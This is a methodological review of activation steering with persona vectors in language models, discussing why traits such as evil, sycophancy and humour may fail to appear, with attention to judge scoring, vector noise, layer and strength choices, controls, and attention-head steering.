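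The mean can also hide how the effect is spread across answers. A mean gain of 11 with a standard deviation near 30 would result if one answer in eight scored 90 and the others zero. The same mean could come from every answer turning very slightly nasty, which would imply something quite different about what the model can do. Reporting the share of answers above 50 alongside the mean distinguishes the two cases.

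### What the test lets the model show

Test prompts are supposed to be neutral, but a prompt can be so neutral that the trait has no chance to appear. A question about how refrigerators work, for example, would give a sycophantic model little to flatter. One of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' prompts includes someone to please, a manager who asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement "when it clearly wasn't". If a prompt invites the trait too openly, unsteered answers will already score high, leaving little room for steering to raise the score.

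Prompt format alone can greatly change a vector's measured effect. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the evil vector from character descriptions raised the score by 11.2 points on description prompts, 21.5 on dialogues and 6.7 on narration. In a second base model, Apertus-8B, the corresponding vector had its largest effect on description prompts, so dialogue isn't always the better test. It makes sense to try at least two formats before calling a vector weak.

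Feng and colleagues report a more striking case. Their "self-interested" vector had little effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But when they steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward the same end of the agreeableness scale, there called "antagonistic", its answers averaged 4.75 out of 5 on PersonalityBench, an outside benchmark with about 90 situational questions per Big Five trait. A simple prompt did just as well. The model, judge, questions and trait name all differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the contrast makes it risky to generalize the low score for selfishness in Qwen to other language models.

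Length limits can also hide a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues allow 64 tokens, which is enough for an insult or a threat, but several of their published examples break off mid-sentence. A joke cut off before its punchline scores as a dull anecdote, and a manipulative plan may be cut off after its friendly opening. Feng and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens on PersonalityBench. To see whether a limit matters, one can generate a sample of longer answers and have the judge score each twice, once complete and once cut at the original limit.

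Some traits, such as holding a grudge or keeping a lie consistent, can only be seen over more than one turn of conversation. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 dialogues with eight scenarios each, in which the model has to stay in character while its mood changes. In one, a food truck owner with a growing queue is invited to join a local association. The unsteered model gave a polite, orderly reply, while the steered one sounded harried.

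For this benchmark, Feng and colleagues dropped absolute scores and showed the judge a steered and an unsteered answer side by side. The steered answers won overall in 73 to 91 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. They say that pairwise comparison picks up subtle differences better than absolute scoring, which is plausible because two answers that would both score 5 out of 100 can still differ visibly. With 200 independent pairs, there is an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 percent. However, a high win rate does not measure the size of the difference, and a tiny but reliable change in tone could produce it. Pairwise comparison is therefore good for checking whether a flat score hides any change, provided the order of the two answers is random.

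### Questionnaires and behaviour

Some studies measure the trait with a personality questionnaire that the model fills in about itself, rather than by scoring its open answers. This is quick, but it can give the opposite result from a test of behaviour.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve instruct models a Big Five questionnaire, a questionnaire on self-regulation, and a set of tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they had the model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then presented the same dilemma with a contrary opinion from the user. Other tasks measured social bias and honesty. Only about 24 percent of the links between a questionnaire trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52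 percent ran in the direction found in studies of people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

They then used system prompts (not vectors) to make the models more agreeable, and calculated how well each measure predicted whether the prompt was present. In one regression, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable prompt by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across three versions of the prompt, the effect on sycophancy was weak and inconsistent, though not always absent. Whether the prompt appeared to work therefore depended heavily on which measure was used.

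The sycophancy task may have been too loosely related to the trait. A person can be agreeable and still keep a moral view when somebody disagrees, and the expected link between agreeableness and sycophancy comes from research on humans. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) addresses this objection by turning the questionnaire statements into scenarios. Self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models and four traits.

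Self-reports might also fail to match behavior because human trait words don't fit language models. To avoid this problem, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) derives its traits from how models behave. It compares self-reports with 2,500 open-ended answers, rated by 151 people and three judge models, and still finds a gap between the two.

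Human self-reports are also a weak standard. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review by Dang, King and Inzlicht in which questionnaires and behavioural measures of the same trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. Some questionnaires match models' behaviour better than the Big Five does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) used a more fine-grained questionnaire and found that, when models took it in the same session as the behavioural task, their intentions and behaviour agreed as closely as people's typically do. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but held for implicit bias and honesty. For sycophancy, the model may only have been staying consistent with questionnaire answers it could still read, although the paper attributes the pattern to differences between the tasks in how the model produces its behaviour.

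So a questionnaire score is poor evidence of whether steering worked, whether the score rises or stays flat. Feng and colleagues give this as their reason for rewriting questionnaire items as scenarios and having a judge score the answers. Bhandari and colleagues used both a questionnaire-based interview and a set of situational questions, and measured the gap between steering up and steering down on a scale from 1 to 5. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average gap was 2.6 points on the interview and about 2.1 on the situational questions. In Ministral-8B, it was 2.3 on the interview and roughly 3 on the situational questions. Both tests showed that steering worked, but which model appeared easier to steer depended on the test.

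## Checking whether the vector carries the trait

If the judge can detect the trait and the score still doesn't rise, the next thing to check is the steering vector. Most vectors point only partly toward the trait. How closely they align with it matters because many steering rules, including the one Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, scale every vector to a fixed length. If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction that produces the trait, it pushes toward the trait only 30 percent as strongly as a perfectly aligned vector would. The rest of the push may do nothing, change the answers in some unrelated way, or make them incoherent.

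### Too few answers

Each pair of opposite answers gives one activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose every difference consists of the true trait direction plus random variation that is q times as long. Averaging n pairs shrinks the variation by a factor of √n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random variation is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the cosine similarity between the vector and the true direction is about

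1 / √(1 + q²/n)

With q = 5, this is 0.60 for 14 pairs, 0.89 for 100 and 0.95 for 250.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how quickly real steering vectors converge as training pairs are added, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. It compared vectors built from random subsets of 500 pairs with the vector built from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the vectors being compared share training pairs. Vectors for behaviours that were hard to steer needed more pairs to converge.

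Persona experiments often have less data than this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues started from 100 prompts per trait, and in their dialogue format only 14 percent of the generated pairs passed the filter. If that format also started from 100 prompts, about 14 pairs remained. But they found that vectors from snapshots with low pass rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later ones.

Building a vector from more data may also make stronger steering possible. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the number of examples behind their vectors for Llama 3.1 8B. For a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose. This is expected if random variation in the vector damages the text and averaging removes it.

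A researcher can check for noise without rerunning the steering experiment by splitting the pairs into two random halves, building a vector from each, and computing the cosine similarity R between the two vectors. Under the assumptions above, the full vector's cosine similarity with the true direction is about √(2R/(1 + R)). If R is 0.5, that similarity is about 0.82, which is good enough for most purposes. If R is 0.05, it is about 0.31, and the researcher should collect more answers before drawing any conclusion about the model.

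### Differences other than the trait

A high R shows only that the vector is stable. If all the humorous answers are short and all the serious ones long, both halves of the data will give a similar direction, which mostly reflects length. If the activation difference due to length is perpendicular to the difference due to humour and three times as large, the vector will have a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with the humour direction, however many answers are used to compute it.

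The filter can introduce such differences too. Suppose a model's evil answers pass mainly on questions about revenge, while its harmless answers pass on every question. The subtraction then no longer cancels the topic, and the vector partly represents revenge. Keeping an answer only if the opposite answer to the same question also passes prevents this, but it discards data. Refusals that the judge fails to filter out cause a similar problem, because they make the vector partly a direction for refusing.

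Moskvoretskii and colleagues edited the example dialogues by hand so that the evil and harmless versions matched in style. For narration, they told the model that drafted the example stories to write plainly, without metaphors or dramatic phrasing. Even so, it is hard to make two sets of texts differ only in malice.

Comparing the two sets of answers on length, sentiment and vocabulary takes a few minutes. If they differ on length, one can build a separate vector from long and short neutral answers, scale it to length 1, and remove it from the persona vector:

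v′ = v − (v · u) u

Here u is the length direction and v · u measures how much of v lies along it. If v′ steers better than v at the same strength, part of v's strength was going into changing length. The method fails when the unwanted feature is part of the trait. For example, removing brevity from a vector for "curt" removes much of the curtness.

### Three vectors for "evil"

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built evil vectors from character descriptions, narration and dialogue, and comparing them shows how much a vector depends on the answers used to build it. The gains and coherence scores below are averages over test prompts in all three formats.

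| Built from | Pairs passing the filter | Mean steering gain | Mean coherence when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Narration | 28% | 12.2 | 71.6 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 | 70.7 |

The gains were similar, but the cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. They were still far closer than two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, whose cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

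The description vector produced about as much evil as the narration vector but lowered coherence by about 16 points more. At matched coherence, the narration vector might therefore have looked stronger, even though most answers in the format it came from failed the filter.

Noise might explain the low cosines. If each format began with 100 prompts and q were 5, the formula above predicts a cosine of only about 0.52 between the description and dialogue vectors, even if both formats had the same true direction. The vectors barely changed when a different judge filtered the answers, but this rules out noise only if the model wrote new answers for each judge. Split-half cosines for each format would show whether noise is the explanation.

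Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the directions really differ. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, they compared seven types of prompt on the 36 sets of questions that Braun later used. The prompts differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. Each vector came from 250 training samples, enough for repeated vectors from one prompt type to be nearly identical. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types still had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. All seven types raised the preference for the target answer on average, and none was clearly best.

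The evil vectors also seem to produce somewhat different kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the steered answers by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind for every vector. The description vector produced more harm in response to a threatened ego, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the service of an ideal and very little sadism. The human check on these labels was small, with only seven cases involving an ideal and two involving a threatened ego, so the exact mix is uncertain.

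These results make it risky to assume that a model has a single evil direction. When steering fails, building a second vector from a different kind of text is much more informative than repeating the first procedure.

### Traits made of several parts

If a trait comes in several forms, their average may represent none of them well. Suppose half the humorous answers use puns, half use deadpan understatement, and the two forms have perpendicular directions of equal length. Their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. With four such forms, the similarity drops to 0.5. Sorting the positive answers by form and building a vector for each shows whether this has happened, although each vector is then based on less data.

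Combining existing vectors may not solve the problem. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* examines pairs of tendencies, such as exploring possibilities and checking logic. It extracts a direction for each tendency, then a separate direction from characters who score high or low on both together. Across twelve pairs, the joint direction was closer to a weighted sum of its own two parts than to a sum of unrelated ones, but a substantial part of it lay outside either sum. Some of that remainder must be sampling noise, since each direction was computed from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters. The paper does not show whether the remainder affects behaviour.

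Imitating a real person is probably an extreme case, since it involves biographical facts, a field of expertise and a way of speaking. When Bas and Novak steered toward public figures such as Marie Curie, the mean trait score was 51.4, compared with 89.1 for ordinary prompting of Llama. They suggest that a vector can change the style of an answer but can't supply knowledge that isn't already active in the context. This is plausible, but they steered at only one layer, so the low score could also reflect their choice of layer.

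### Why behaviour can't single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no test of a model's outputs could ever identify a unique steering vector. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. For a small push of strength α along v,

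change in logits ≈ α · J · v

The matrix J holds the sensitivity of each logit to each number in the residual stream. Suppose a nonzero vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so J · v₀ = 0. Then J · (v + v₀) = J · v, and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

In the earlier toy model of steering, the humour vector was (2, 0). If later layers ignored the second number, (2, 5) and (2, −3) would work equally well, even though their cosine similarity with each other is −0.57.

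The proof holds only where the linear approximation does, and it requires a v₀ that has no effect at all. Such a vector may not exist. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and vocabularies have many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so J need not send any nonzero vector exactly to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would need to have no effect on any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary mainly along about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But later layers could still use dimensions along which activations vary little, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the connection.

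Their experiments support a weaker claim. They steered two models toward five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added a random direction perpendicular to the steering vector. Trait scores from automatic classifiers changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. But in a later test with different sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to classifier variance, which is odd because the differences are divided by the standard deviation, so a noisier classifier should make them smaller.

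Measured by their logits, the outputs were far from identical. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction of the same length as the steering vector moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering had. In Llama, it moved them 54 to 84 percent as far.

Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further than adding a perpendicular vector to it. In Qwen, the addition moved them about 0.7 times as far as the replacement. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change √2 times as long as adding the perpendicular one, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if the added direction were no more harmless than any other.

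Many different vectors can therefore produce similar trait scores while changing the text in other ways. A researcher who adds one vector and sees no effect has not shown that the model is unable to express the trait. A good vector may also fail because its push toward the trait is too weak. If half of its squared length lies in directions with little effect on the trait, scaling it to a fixed length leaves the push only 71 percent as strong, and a higher coefficient may be enough to fix this.

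### Whether geometry predicts success

It would be useful to know from the activations alone whether a vector is likely to work. Braun and colleagues tested two measures on their 36 behaviours. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. The other is separation. They projected the activations onto the line through the positive and negative averages and calculated

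d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻)/2)

The two groups hardly overlap at a d′ of 4 and mostly overlap at a d′ of 0.5. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with high agreement or high d′, and it backfired on fewer questions.

Steering backfired on roughly a third of the test questions, making the target answer less likely relative to its opposite. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour. Braun and colleagues note that Tan and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2024. According to Bas and Novak, Tan and colleagues also found that spurious biases accounted for much of the effect on individual inputs, and that some behaviours resisted steering at every layer and strength. A mean gain near zero can therefore hide large gains on some questions and large losses on others. Plotting the gain for each question shows this if each question has enough sampled answers.

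Bas and Novak reached a different conclusion about geometry. Across 50 behaviours, their measure of separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score (p = 0.756). With 50 data points, this is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.32 and 0.24, so it rules out a strong positive link but not a weak one. The two studies measured quite different things:

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
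|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2-7B-Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Behaviours | 36, tested by multiple choice | 50, tested by free text |
| Predictor | Consistency of the differences, and separation relative to spread | Size of the gap between positive and negative examples |
| Outcome | Change in preference for the target answer | Mean trait score after steering |
| Finding | Both measures predict steering success | No link |

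The size of an average difference is hard to interpret without knowing the spread around it. With few examples, random variation makes the average difference longer, so a long vector may simply be noisy. Bas and Novak observed something like this. As they added examples, the raw difference shrank while steering improved. It is also unclear what they correlated, because the paper describes the predictor both as a difference in activations and as a difference in the examples' trait scores.

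Their outcome is a problem as well, because a trait score without a baseline can be high even when the vector is useless.

The positive result also has a weakness, because Braun and colleagues did not rescale their vectors to a common length. Consistent activation differences average to a longer vector because they cancel less, so behaviours with high agreement may have shown larger effects simply because their vectors were longer. Braun also found that individual activation differences tended to be longer for the more steerable behaviours. The link with backfiring is harder to explain by length, since a longer vector in a bad direction should still backfire. However, these tests used one model and a single answer token, so it isn't clear how well the measures predict success in free text.

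When a persona vector fails, low agreement suggests noise, mixed forms of the trait, or a trait without a consistent direction. A split-half test distinguishes noise from the other two. High agreement is less informative, because a consistent difference in length would also produce it.

### Detecting a trait and producing it

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) found that their Big Five directions worked better as probes than as steering vectors. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers in character. They then gave the model these descriptions of the characters, recorded its activations as it answered ordinary questions, and fitted a direction for each trait to predict the characters' scores.

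On adjectives not used in the fitting, the directions cleanly separated those associated with high levels of each trait from those associated with low levels. In a forced-choice task, the model picked five of ten statements that suited it, and steering with the directions shifted its choices between extraverted and introverted statements. Steering had little influence in open-ended writing or when the prompt contained additional context.

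A toy example shows how the best detector can be a worse steering vector. Suppose the first number in the residual stream rises with humour but also varies with the topic, while the second varies with the topic in the same way but is unrelated to humour. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the topic, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). Suppose also that later layers produce jokes in response to the first number alone. A push of length 1 along (1, −1) raises that number by only 0.71, and the rest of the push disturbs the topic. The difference of averages points along (1, 0), so it steers better even though it detects humour less accurately.

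The same thing can happen with regression. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting. A trait measured by ten five-point questions has at most 41 possible scores, so this leaves at most 41 points to fit in thousands of dimensions. Infinitely many directions fit so few points perfectly, so a good fit is no reason to expect that the chosen direction affects what the model writes.

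Their result may also depend on how they applied the vectors. They added each one only at the last token of the prompt, whereas persona steering normally adds it at every generated token. Adding it once may be enough to change a one-off choice between statements, but the effect may fade over a paragraph. So their result doesn't show that the vectors would fail under the usual procedure.

A working detector is also only limited evidence of ability. Suppose a probe separates jokes from serious text in a model that steering can't make funny. The model represents some difference between the two, but it may still be unable to write a good joke.

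### Random and shuffled controls

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the two controls missing from Zeng and colleagues' 53-trait audit. In the random-direction control, they applied a random vector at the same layer and with the same length and coefficient as the real one. In the shuffled-label control, they took the answers used to compute the real vector, swapped each answer's positive or negative label with a probability of one half, and recalculated the difference.

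They ran three of each for all four traits at five snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. Wherever they could build a real vector, its gain was 3 to 10 times larger than the controls' gains, which stayed near zero. The evil controls never raised the evil score, so the judge wasn't simply scoring damaged text as evil. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points.

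These controls make it very unlikely that the gains came merely from disturbing the model, or that any split of the same answers into two groups would have produced a similar vector. They don't show that the vector is specific to the trait. If the evil answers were also shorter or more emotional, shuffling the labels would remove those differences along with the difference in evil, and the real vector would still beat its controls. A better test of specificity is to steer with the vector for a related trait. If a vector for impoliteness raised the evil score as much as the evil vector did, the evil vector might just be a vector for hostility. This is a real possibility because the directions for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during pretraining.

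The controls also don't show that the vector is the best available or the only one that works. The description, narration and dialogue vectors could all outperform random directions by a wide margin while pointing in different directions from one another.

Shuffling the labels usually leaves a little of the trait in the control vector. With 72 answers on each side, the shuffled groups typically differ by chance by about 8 percentage points in their share of evil answers, so the control points slightly toward or away from the trait. Scaling the vector up to full length magnifies this trait component. Swapping exactly half the labels on each side avoids the problem.

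Three controls are also too few to judge a single result. If the real vector were no better than the controls, it would have a one in four chance of beating all three. With nineteen controls, that chance would fall to one in twenty.

Controls are even more useful when steering seems to have failed. Suppose a sycophancy vector leaves the score unchanged, while random vectors of the same length lower it by 8 points. This suggests the sycophancy vector carries some of the trait, because it offset the drop that a push of that size usually causes. If the random vectors also leave the score unchanged, the result is a genuine null for that vector at that layer and strength.

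## Checking where and how strongly the vector is applied

A good steering vector can still fail if it goes in at the wrong layer or the wrong strength. Feng and colleagues applied their vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at five layers, always with a coefficient of 1. Three of the ten traits show how much the layer can matter:

| Layer | Careless | Nervous | Outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.8 | 13.0 | 45.4 |
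| 5 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 48.3 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 17.2 | 56.5 |
| 15 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 45.5 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 63.9 |

The gain for "careless" is 82 points at layer 20 but only 13 at layer 15, so a researcher who tried only layer 15 might conclude that the model can barely write carelessly.

The strength of the vector matters as much as the layer. In a separate run at the chosen layer, "nervous" scored 13.0 without steering, 45.6 at a coefficient of 1 and 96.8 at a coefficient of 2. With a threshold of 50, the same vector fails at 1 and succeeds almost completely at 2. "Solitary" went from 30.5 to 46.3 to 62.4 over the same settings and was still rising at the highest coefficient, so its maximum is unknown. "Self-interested" stayed low at every layer and strength tested, so these settings don't explain every low score.

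The layer comparison also doesn't separate where the vector is applied from how strongly. Feng and colleagues add α · v without rescaling v, but the lengths of v and of a typical activation both vary between layers. A coefficient of 1 may therefore be a weaker intervention at layer 15 than at layer 20. Layer 15 scores badly at that coefficient, but it might work better at a higher one.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason for the jump at layer 20. They built persona vectors throughout the same Qwen model and compared their directions. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply at layer 20, and then stayed nearly constant. A vector from layer 15 therefore points in a different direction from those in later layers. This doesn't explain the drop at layer 25, by which point the direction is stable. Perhaps too few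 layers remain for the vector to affect the text, or the vector is too weak there.

The layer doesn't always seem to matter. Frising and Balcells saw no systematic differences when they varied it in Llama 3.3 70B, but their vectors had little influence on open-ended writing anyway, so there was little difference between layers to detect.

### Too weak and too strong

Each vector has a usable range of strengths. Below that range the answers look unsteered, and above it they become repetitive or nonsensical. The range can be narrow. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) steered Qwen-3B toward acknowledging what a user had shared instead of offering feedback. On 60 prompts that called for acknowledgement, the model gave it 65 percent of the time without steering, 82 percent at a coefficient of 0.5, and 98 percent at 1.0. At 1.5 the text was incoherent, so a sweep that jumped from 0 to 1.5 would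 have missed the effect.

Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on their 50 behaviours. Trait scores rose at low coefficients, peaked, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout the range, approaching zero at large coefficients. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, kept improving with stronger steering.

Beyond the peak, a trait score depends mostly on how the judge scores damaged text, so it isn't evidence about the model's ability. A judge may give garbled violence a high score for evil and a garbled joke a low score for humour. A low score can also come from either side of the peak, so if a vector scores 15 at the only coefficient tested, the researcher can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

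This especially affects studies that report a trait only at a high coefficient, such as the 53-trait audit, because a vector that worked well at half that strength could show a gain near zero or below. Bas and Novak's averages have a similar problem. Their steered answers had a mean coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, so many of the scores probably come from coefficients beyond the peak.

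Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the peak mathematically. They analyse a simplified model that turns each context directly into probabilities for the next token, and they assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. For a token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts that show the trait, minus its average log-probability in contexts that don't. Their assumptions then imply that steering with coefficient α changes the probability p(z) to

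p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(α · M(z))

Steering favours tokens with a high M, but the probabilities must still add up to 1, so a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the current distribution. This average rises with α, so eventually every token loses probability except those with the highest M, whose combined probability approaches 1.

Suppose a model steered toward humour has three options for its next word. "The" is neutral (M = 0), "pun" suits a joke (M = 2), and "haha" hardly ever appears outside humorous text (M = 4). Their probabilities change as follows:

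| α | "the" | "pun" | "haha" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

"Pun" peaks at about 32 percent near α = 1.1. By α = 3, the model writes almost nothing but "haha", a common form of coherence collapse.

The theory treats each concept as its own set of tokens and allows only one concept per context, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues accept is unrealistic. However, they tested its predictions on eleven language models and report that the results agree. The theory implies that the peak shifts from prompt to prompt, so a single coefficient will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Even the best single coefficient can give an average score well below what the model would reach if the coefficient were tuned for each prompt.

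Strong steering can damage skills too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by Stickland and colleagues in which large steering coefficients sometimes reduced a model's performance about as much as halving its pretraining compute would. If humour needs planning and timing, steering strong enough to make the model joke may also make its jokes worse.

Standard benchmarks often fail to detect the collapse. Izawa and colleagues measured performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while steering the model. For five of their six traits, performance fell by no more than 0.5 percent, even at steering strengths that made the model's prose incoherent. This is plausible because choosing a letter is much easier than writing a coherent paragraph. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, did not reliably track the collapse either, so neither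 measure can replace the judge's coherence score.

### Putting coefficients on a common scale

The same raw coefficient can steer one model strongly and have a negligible effect on another. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the same procedure needed coefficients of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to a difference in how the two sets of feature vectors were scaled. But its formula divides each vector by its length, which should cancel that difference. It seems more likely that Gemma's activation vectors are much longer.

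Activation lengths also vary within a model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that they grow with model size, so a steering vector of fixed length is relatively weaker in larger models. They vary with depth too, and according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the same coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

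The remedy is to express strength relative to the length of a typical activation, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports this relative strength next to each raw coefficient. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* instead scales the added vector to a fraction of each token's activation length, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Without this scaling, a comparison between checkpoints can wrongly suggest that a model is unable to express a trait. Suppose typical activations have a length of 20 in an early checkpoint and 80 in a late one, and a researcher adds a vector of length 12 to both. The vector's length is 60 percent of a typical activation's in the early checkpoint and 15 percent in the late one. If the usable range is 20 to 50 percent in both, the early checkpoint writes nonsense and the late one shows no change. Both get low trait scores,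 though both might express the trait at 30 percent.

Steering two models at the same relative strength may still affect them differently, because a few very large values can dominate the length of an activation, and one model's vector may match the trait better than another's. Each model therefore needs its own sweep of steering strengths, and the fair comparison is between the best scores the models reach at similar coherence.

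### Steering attention heads

Adding a vector at a more specific place in the model can also widen its usable range. Each transformer layer has an attention part, followed by an MLP that processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several heads, which draw information from earlier tokens and add their own outputs to the residual stream. Researchers usually add a persona vector after both parts, where the residual stream also carries facts, topic and grammar. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering there amplifies a lot of unrelated noise.

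Researchers built a separate persona vector for each attention head and measured how much it contributed to the persona vector of the attention component as a whole. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same three heads in layer 20 ranked highest for all six traits tested. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had three such heads in layer 14. When the researchers switched off high-ranking heads in Qwen's most responsive layers, the model largely stopped expressing the traits its system prompt asked for, although its text remained coherent. Switching off random heads had no such effect.

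To compare places to steer, Izawa and colleagues found the best trait score available at each coherence floor, starting at 80, and averaged these scores up to the highest coherence that every method could reach. For humour in Qwen, the averages were:

| Where the vector goes in | Average best trait score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
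| Output of the whole attention part | 28.9 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 |

Steering three heads scores more than three times as high as the standard method (first row) in the same model, so the standard method's low score reflects the method rather than a missing ability.

The exact numbers depend on the unusual "neutral" system prompts used while steering toward a trait. The ones for evil told the model to be ethical and avoid harm, so the vector had to overcome a contrary instruction. If the humour prompts likewise asked for seriousness, 17.8 probably understates the effect of residual-stream steering without a system prompt.

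Steering attention heads isn't always best. For hallucination in Llama, it averaged 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream after attention. In two larger models, Izawa and colleagues found the relevant heads spread over several layers, so steering at one layer may miss more of them as models grow.

### Choosing layers for each prompt

Bhandari and colleagues steered at two layers, one fixed for each trait and one chosen for each prompt. To find the fixed layer, they gave each model short neutral prompts, made a small change at each layer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. They picked the layer where the change had the largest effect. They chose the second layer by running a similar check on each new prompt, and gave the fixed layer a weight of 0.8 and the second layer 0.2.

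This is a sensible response to the variation between prompts. But the check measures how much the output changes, not whether the trait increases, so a layer where any disturbance scrambles the text would also score well. A researcher can use the check to shorten a list of layers, but trait score and coherence are better criteria for the final choice.

Bhandari and colleagues used the highest strength that kept average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or above in both steering directions. This keeps the text readable, though the trait score may have peaked at a lower strength. They kept the length of the added vector constant across prompts and didn't scale it to the activations, so their coefficients are hard to compare between models.

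### When the model recovers in mid-answer

A steered answer can begin with the intended effect and then lose it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by asking models to explain things such as how to calculate probabilities while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions. The model began its explanation with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible account of probability. The judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 for answering the question and the second 75. The vector was active throughout, and the second attempt included a stray reference to a law of optics.

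Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8 percent of 4,877 steered answers. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent, and none of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, slightly below the point where the average first attempt scored 30. Weaker steering left less to correct, while stronger steering made the text break down before the model could recover.

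The model doesn't need to detect the vector itself to do this. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered answers that had gone off topic and let the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model, so reading the strange text is enough. What happens after the restart is harder to explain. They compared how well the steered model stayed on topic after three kinds of opening:

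- With no opening supplied, its continuation scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic opening of the same length as the correction, it scored 30.4.
- After its own correction, it scored 54.5.

On-topic text therefore helps the model resist the vector, but accounts for only about half of the improvement.

For persona steering, the equivalent would be an answer that opens with two cruel sentences, apologises, and continues politely. The whole answer might score 20, although its opening shows that the model can write cruelly. Scoring the first and last thirds separately reveals this pattern, and searching for phrases such as "wait" or "let me start again" finds the cases where the model explicitly corrects itself.

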